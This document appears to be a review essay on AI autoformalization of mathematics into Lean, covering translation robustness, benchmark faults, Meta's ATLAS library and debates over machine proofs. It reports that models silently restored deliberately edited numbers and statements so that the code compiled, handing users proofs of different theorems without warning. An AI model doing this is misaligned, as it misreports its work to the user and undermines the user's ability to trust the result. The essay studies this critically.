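A faithful translator should also give equivalent results for two wordings of the same theorem. Feng and colleagues reworded theorems by fixed rules, for example turning "if … then" into "whenever", and tested four OpenAI models and three smaller specialized ones. They report that the OpenAI models gave equivalent statements for 19 to 56% of the pairs. That range is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which both versions compiled for at most 21% of pairs. Their more useful finding is that when both versions compiled, the two statements were nearly always equivalent. Rewording mostly affected whether the code compiled, not what it meant, and an agent that can run Lean can repair many of the compilation failures.

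Models can undo changes to a proof when they translate it into Lean. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 edits to competition and school problems, each changing one number or symbol or deleting the justification for one step. Seven models then translated the theorems and proofs into Lean. When the edit changed a number or symbol in the proof, Gemini-3.1-Pro restored the original in 92 to 96% of the outputs that clearly contained one version or the other. ProofBridge and ProofFlow, two systems built to translate proofs, did so in 55 to 80%. In one case the edited proof rewrote 4 as 5², and ProofBridge put back 2².

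Bastounis and colleagues had shown this kind of silent repair in a single chat about a cubic polynomial, and here it was the usual outcome. The prompts encouraged it by asking for Lean code that compiles, since Lean will not accept a proof that 4 = 5². But Gemini-3.1-Pro also restored the original in 73 to 86% of cases when the edit was in the theorem's statement. A user whose theorem contains a mistake might then receive a Lean proof of a different theorem, with no warning. None of the seven models is among the strongest current ones, which may behave differently.

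### Errors in the benchmarks

Even the statements researchers use to test AI provers contain errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, a 2026 audit, used automatic checkers to scan about ten thousand problems in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Most of the 4,833 findings are only warnings, but 398 were confirmed mechanically, for example by a counterexample to the statement or a proof that it is vacuous. Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions that 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and that dividing by zero gives 0.

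That makes roughly 4% of the problems certainly broken. The real figure is probably higher, because a mechanical checker has little chance of detecting a statement that is merely easier than the original. False statements lower a prover's score because they have no valid proof, and vacuous ones raise it because they are trivial to prove. The audit found that corrections moved scores in both directions. ProofNet, an earlier benchmark of undergraduate theorems, also needed correcting, and Feng and colleagues used the corrected edition, ProofNet#. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their own 227 prose statements as defective, including nine that were false as printed in the textbooks.

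### Meta's library of 26 textbooks

A large project can't easily have two readers for every statement. In the spring of 2026, a team at Meta began translating entire textbooks into Lean. Its agents first turned a graduate text of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics into 130,000 lines of Lean in a week (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*). By late May, the team had used thousands of agents on 26 open-access textbooks to produce ATLAS, a library of more than 45,000 definitions, theorems and other declarations (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*).

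Meta's project page, *AutoformBot* (2026), calls ATLAS a "verified library". Lean's kernel can verify the proofs, but SourcePulse's *atlas-lean by facebookresearch*, a third-party summary of the code, says that 92.7% of the declarations have them, which leaves about 3,400 without. It also says that the agents formalized 71.3% of the textbook statements they targeted. Slides that Meta (2026) presented in June describe agents that gave up easily when they found background theory missing, which may explain part of the shortfall.

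The project relied on language models to judge the separate question of whether the statements are faithful. The slides list work with Lean experts on "faithfulness checking, anti-cheating and quality control" among the next steps. Calling the library "verified" therefore overstates what the team had established. A mistake in a textbook library also spreads further than one in an isolated exercise, because every later theorem that uses a wrong definition inherits the error. An expert review of a few hundred randomly chosen statements would help users more than the line count does.

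### A correct file about a different theorem

Lean code can match part of a paper exactly and still leave out the main result. In his post for the Xena Project, Buzzard considers the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October 2026 release that come with Lean code. He says the code for about 38 of them, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality between the multiplicities of two related rings that had been open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The main theorem in the Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but which is not the full conjecture. He has the impression that OpenAI published while some of the formalizations were unfinished. A reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume that the file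 covers everything. Comparing the two statements shows whether it does, and is usually far less work than checking the proof.

The mismatch can also be in a proof's intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues found that some intermediate estimates in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof differ from those in the Lean code. So far, retractions have been forced by other kinds of error. By mid-November, three papers in the release had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

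### When the statement is too long to read

When the definitions are new, even an expert may be unable to tell whether a Lean statement matches the original, because each definition depends on others and a wrong convention in one changes the meaning of everything built on it. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture is long partly because it needs a construction that Mathlib doesn't have yet, the cycle class map, which turns geometric shapes inside a space into algebraic data about the space. A reader checking the new code has to know both the geometry and how Lean encodes it.

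Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in a library called Tau Ceti. According to Reservoir's *Tau Ceti*, people direct and review the library's plans, while AI systems write and maintain all the code under adversarial review. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. Only the definitions, about 5,600 lines, affect what the theorem says, but someone has to find them before checking them.

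Axiom's proof is good evidence that the library has not left out a sporadic group by defining it wrongly. But it doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, such as defining one of the classification's infinite families so loosely that it includes groups that don't belong. The Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture has no proof, so it hasn't been tested in this way.

Among the textbook errors, the statements about logarithms and matrix groups are false, so an attempt to prove them would expose the mistakes. But one of Aristotle's translations in the study by Zhang and colleagues assumed that a series converges absolutely, which the textbook did not. The resulting theorem is weaker but still true, so Lean would accept a proof of it. Both judges and two of the three human reviewers had passed that translation as faithful.

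## Who doubts autoformalization, and do their arguments hold?

Most critics of autoformalization accept that Lean can establish a theorem. They doubt what people conclude from that, for example that the accompanying paper must be sound or that the code is worth having. Some go further and deny that a proof nobody has understood adds anything to mathematics.

### When the paper and the Lean code differ

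Bastounis and colleagues argue that an accepted Lean proof doesn't show that the original informal proof is sound. In their cubic example, the informal argument not only factored the cubic incorrectly but also assumed that x − 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, although it is negative for every x below 1. ChatGPT-6's Lean proof avoided both errors because it used the correct factorization, where x − 1 is squared and its sign doesn't matter. They expect this to keep happening, because an agent revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, without checking that the reasoning still matches the original. If the original is wrong, the agent can only finish by finding a different proof.

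Their main case is OpenAI's proof, from September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force can blow up, meaning that a smooth flow stops being smooth after a finite time. One lemma in the paper concerns a smooth function F on a torus (a square with its opposite edges joined) whose average is zero. It solves the equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative in one fixed direction, and bounds the solution N⁻¹F. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions of the lemma are then:

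Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K depend on m but not on F. The 4 can be explained by splitting F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Solving the equation can enlarge wave k by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by another |k|ᵐ. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F limits wave k to a size of about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both steps its size is at most about 1/|k|³, and the sum of that over all pairs k is finite. The Lean proof uses a bound on one more derivative and sums 1/|k|⁴ instead, so its lemma assumes more about F and is weaker than the paper's.

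The calculation supports the paper's version, so this mismatch doesn't indicate an error, and the Lean proof still reaches the main theorem with the weaker lemma. A second, more substantial mismatch occurs in a step showing that two solutions must coincide. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure by the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of that difference, because the Lean proof uses a more elementary theorem than the one the paper cites. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

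Bastounis and colleagues ask only that referees treat OpenAI's paper like any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they concede that the Lean code "tells us that the theorem is correct". Their conclusion about refereeing holds up well. Avigad and colleagues, who are far more sympathetic to AI, report that many of the papers in OpenAI's October release also diverge from their Lean code. They still have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, but they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

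Villatoro (2026), in *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, was not surprised by the mismatches. He had read the 166-page paper twice and found its ideas convincing but its explanations incomplete in places. He takes the paper to be an AI's summary of the Lean proof, so he thinks people should validate all 423,500 lines of the code itself. He writes that a conceptual error in any line would destroy the proof. This standard is too strict, because an intermediate lemma that differs from what its author intended cannot make the final theorem false. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes a more manageable task, where the reader has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but not every line of the proof.

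### The least number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem and summarize it by saying that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. It defines n₀ as the least natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n₀ + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

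The remark is school algebra if n₀ exists, but it may not. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no least n without a solution, and the textbook has not defined r. A Lean translation can hide this problem because Mathlib's function `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, returns 0 if the set is empty. Then n₀ becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts a proof about a number the textbook never defined.

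They argue that, to avoid this mistake, a translator must work out whether n₀ exists. When there are nine or more x variables, no algorithm can do this for every polynomial. The proof uses the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed how to encode any computer program as a polynomial p, so that p = 0 has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Then n₀ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding this is even harder than the halting problem (whether a program halts on one given input), which no algorithm can solve. The task gets harder without limit as definitions add more layers of "for every" and "there is".

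The theorem rules out a system that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes replies that it cannot tell. It does not imply any particular error rate on ordinary texts, whose authors usually show that a least number exists before they use it. The same limit applies to every other algorithm for checking such a definition, and human referees have no general method either.

A translator could also put the example into Lean without deciding anything, either by stating the existence of n₀ as an explicit assumption or by using the function `Nat.find`, which requires a proof that a suitable number exists. The gap in the textbook would then be visible in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues would have the translator refuse when r is undefined, but that makes the translator responsible for the author's mistakes. The default value 0 is the more practical worry, and it doesn't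 depend on any theorem about computability. Mathlib creates the same kind of problem by defining the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, which misled a reviewer of textbook translations.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a simpler argument that a person has to judge the translation at some point. A machine can check that a Lean statement matches a sentence of prose only by comparing it with a second formal version of the sentence. Checking by machine that the second version matches the prose would require a third, and so on, until a person judges that some formal version means what the sentence means. This shows that Lean cannot certify that AI translations are right, but not that they are often wrong.

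The Lean community's reaction to Meta's library of 26 textbooks gives Bastounis and colleagues better evidence of how often models are wrong. Jack McCarthy looked at one book in which Meta's system had supposedly formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry folder, the system had proved what was already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These forum posts cover the worst parts of one project from the spring and do not measure how often the system is wrong, but they are about real textbooks, and Meta's AI judges had not caught the errors.

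### Code that nobody reuses

The seven signatories of the essay by Avigad and colleagues are Lean experts, several of them central to Mathlib. They don't dispute AI's ability to formalize, but they write that a formal proof "is not worth much if nobody uses it". Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem or Viazovska's theorem on sphere packing, so formalizing them is useful only for what people can do with the code afterwards. By October the sphere packing team had concluded that it was better to discard Gauss's code and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. The signatories expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value either.

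Buzzard signed the essay a few weeks after telling Anthropic that AI-written formalizations were robust enough to build on. The two views are compatible because the agents wrote their theorems to fit that one proof, and other people would often need more general versions.

Jared Duker Lichtman of Math, Inc., argues for speed. According to Hales, he launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project on September 8, 2026, to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, supports it. Lichtman estimates that the project will require 10 billion lines of Lean, about 4,000 times the length of Mathlib, and compares it to the Human Genome Project.

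Asher's main argument is that groups will keep repeating the same work if each one formalizes the background mathematics for itself. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The proof is short, but it relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms took 1.2 million. Asher wants one public library that defines each concept once and proves each result once, with every formal statement linked to the informal result it represents.

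This works only if later projects can use what earlier ones wrote, and Asher admits that the Fermat code falls short. He compared it with its sources and found that its statements are often special cases or repackaged versions of published results. Current tools and hardware are also inadequate for ten billion lines of code, which would be nearly 800 times the size of the Fermat project. Building the Fermat code alone takes about five and a half hours on a 96-core machine, and running comparator then takes another 15 hours on a single core and up to 300 gigabytes of memory.

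The two camps therefore want much the same library, but disagree about whether to start producing it before anyone knows how to keep it usable. Avigad and colleagues have the stronger evidence here. Cheap agents may one day clean up the code, but Gauss's code was easier to replace than to repair. They also claim that a poor formalization is worse than none, but this is a prediction, based on the fear that a huge, bad library would discourage people from writing a good one and set the field back by decades. So far the sphere packing team and Buzzard have both carried on after an AI company finished first. This is only weak evidence against the fear, because both had already worked on their projects for years, and a student choosing a thesis topic might decide differently.

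Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes a slower approach that uses the same tools. His collaborator David Muñoz-Lahoz set out to build a reusable library for one small field, the theory of Banach lattices, with AI writing the code. Within two months he had added the core theory, and then he began teaching colleagues to contribute.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

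Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have held the most radical objection for almost fifty years. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which people read, criticize, generalize and use it, and that long mechanical verifications never go through this process. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's release of 722 papers, which they call industrial pollution. They hold that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof.

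Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case is about definitions. Euler's formula says that the corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron satisfy V − E + F = 2. Euler had no precise definition that excluded a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the answer is 0, or a cube with a hollow inside it, for which it is 4. Mathematicians took about a century to settle what "polyhedron" should mean. A system that translates a conjecture into Lean has to make all such choices at once, and it can easily prove a trivial version by mistake. Errors in textbook translations show that this danger is real. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, and the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a counterexample.

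Their arguments about whether the proof checker can be trusted are weaker. They say that a reader of a Lean proof must trust the language model that produced it, but the kernel checks the proof regardless of who wrote it. They cite the papers OpenAI withdrew as evidence that the automated pipeline is fragile, but none of those three papers had Lean code. They also blame the false Collatz disproof on blind spots that nanoda shared with the official kernel, but the two programs had different bugs. They are right that all software may contain errors, including the compiler and the operating system under the kernel. Running several independent kernels reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

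The argument from usefulness is harder to dismiss. Even if the definitions are right and the software is perfect, a Lean check gives only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and DeMillo and Lipton ask what anyone can do with it. Mathematicians value a proof for techniques they can use elsewhere, and they have honoured second proofs of theorems that nobody doubted, such as the elementary proof of the prime number theorem by Erdős and Atle Selberg. Bastounis and colleagues quote a similar point from a declaration that 25 Fields medalists initiated in September 2026, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

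De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must by definition be something people can share, understand and learn from, so they don't count the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026. One can define "proof" that way, but the definition has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true, which mathematicians had wanted to know since 1859. Many results assume the hypothesis, so knowing whether it is true matters a great deal for them.

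Machine-made results can also enter the social process. Avigad and colleagues name two that added to understanding and that other mathematicians built on, OpenAI's work on the Erdős distance problem and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. DeMillo and Lipton allow for this. They would not outlaw Lean proofs, and they propose a test that an AI company could pass. The company would choose one good theorem and send someone to explain it and take questions at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts. The talk would test whether anyone at the company understands the theorem, which checking the proof in Lean does not show.

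Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, takes a milder view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. In an example he takes from the mathematician David Bessis, people become convinced that a straight line can't cross a circle at three points by trying to picture it and failing. Lean automates the sceptic who keeps asking for reasons, but readers who see only the certificate don't experience having their own doubts answered.

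That fairly describes what a certificate lacks, but it also applies to most of what mathematicians believe. They regularly cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, trusting the author and one or two referees. Lean's check has the advantage that anyone with a large enough computer can rerun it.

### What the users rely on, and what they still check

Hales is the clearest example of someone who needed the single bit, whether a proof is correct. He values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. His proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on computer calculations that, as Lee notes, were hard to verify by hand. The social process of checking proofs was not enough to settle doubts about it, and they lasted until a team formalized the proof.

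When Taylor only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, he lets a language model write nearly all the Lean code, but when he wants to explore a proof, he guides the definitions and statements himself. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations usually has five or six separate parts that must fit together at the end. Formalizing them as he goes gives him checkpoints, so he can take bigger risks with the rest. He still thinks that human-led formalization to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem.

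He also checks that the Lean versions of his papers are correct. He says about ten hours of classes prepared him well enough, even though he was probably the worst student on the course. This is encouraging, but he already knew his own theorems thoroughly. Nobody has measured how many errors such a reader misses, though reviewers in the study of textbook statements did miss some.

Seewoo Lee, who works on the human sphere packing project, sees benefits in formal proofs that DeMillo and Lipton say they cannot supply. Lee points out that one can change a number in a formal theorem and see where the proof breaks. After Terence Tao's team formalized a theorem about the structure of certain sets with a bound of 2K¹², someone lowered the exponent to 11 by adjusting one constant, and updating the Lean proof seemed fairly easy. Lee's team replaced a technical part of Viazovska's argument with a more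 direct one because it was easier to formalize. Bastounis and colleagues would count that as a departure from the source, which it is, but the team made the change knowingly and learned something from it.

Lee is as careful as the critics to say that Lean establishes only the formal statement, relative to its axioms and assumptions. The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, dated June 2, 2026, warns that with formalizations the difficulty lies in "the translation between computer-encoded and human presentations of concepts". Taylor could agree with that, since he does that part of the work himself. Both sides want a competent person to read the statement and its definitions, and neither thinks that Lean code excuses a referee from reading the paper. Buzzard's four questions provide a routine for checking the statement and definitions. He wrote in his Xena Project post that nobody had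 yet worked through the questions for many of the papers in OpenAI's release, though he had no reason to expect that any of the papers would fail.
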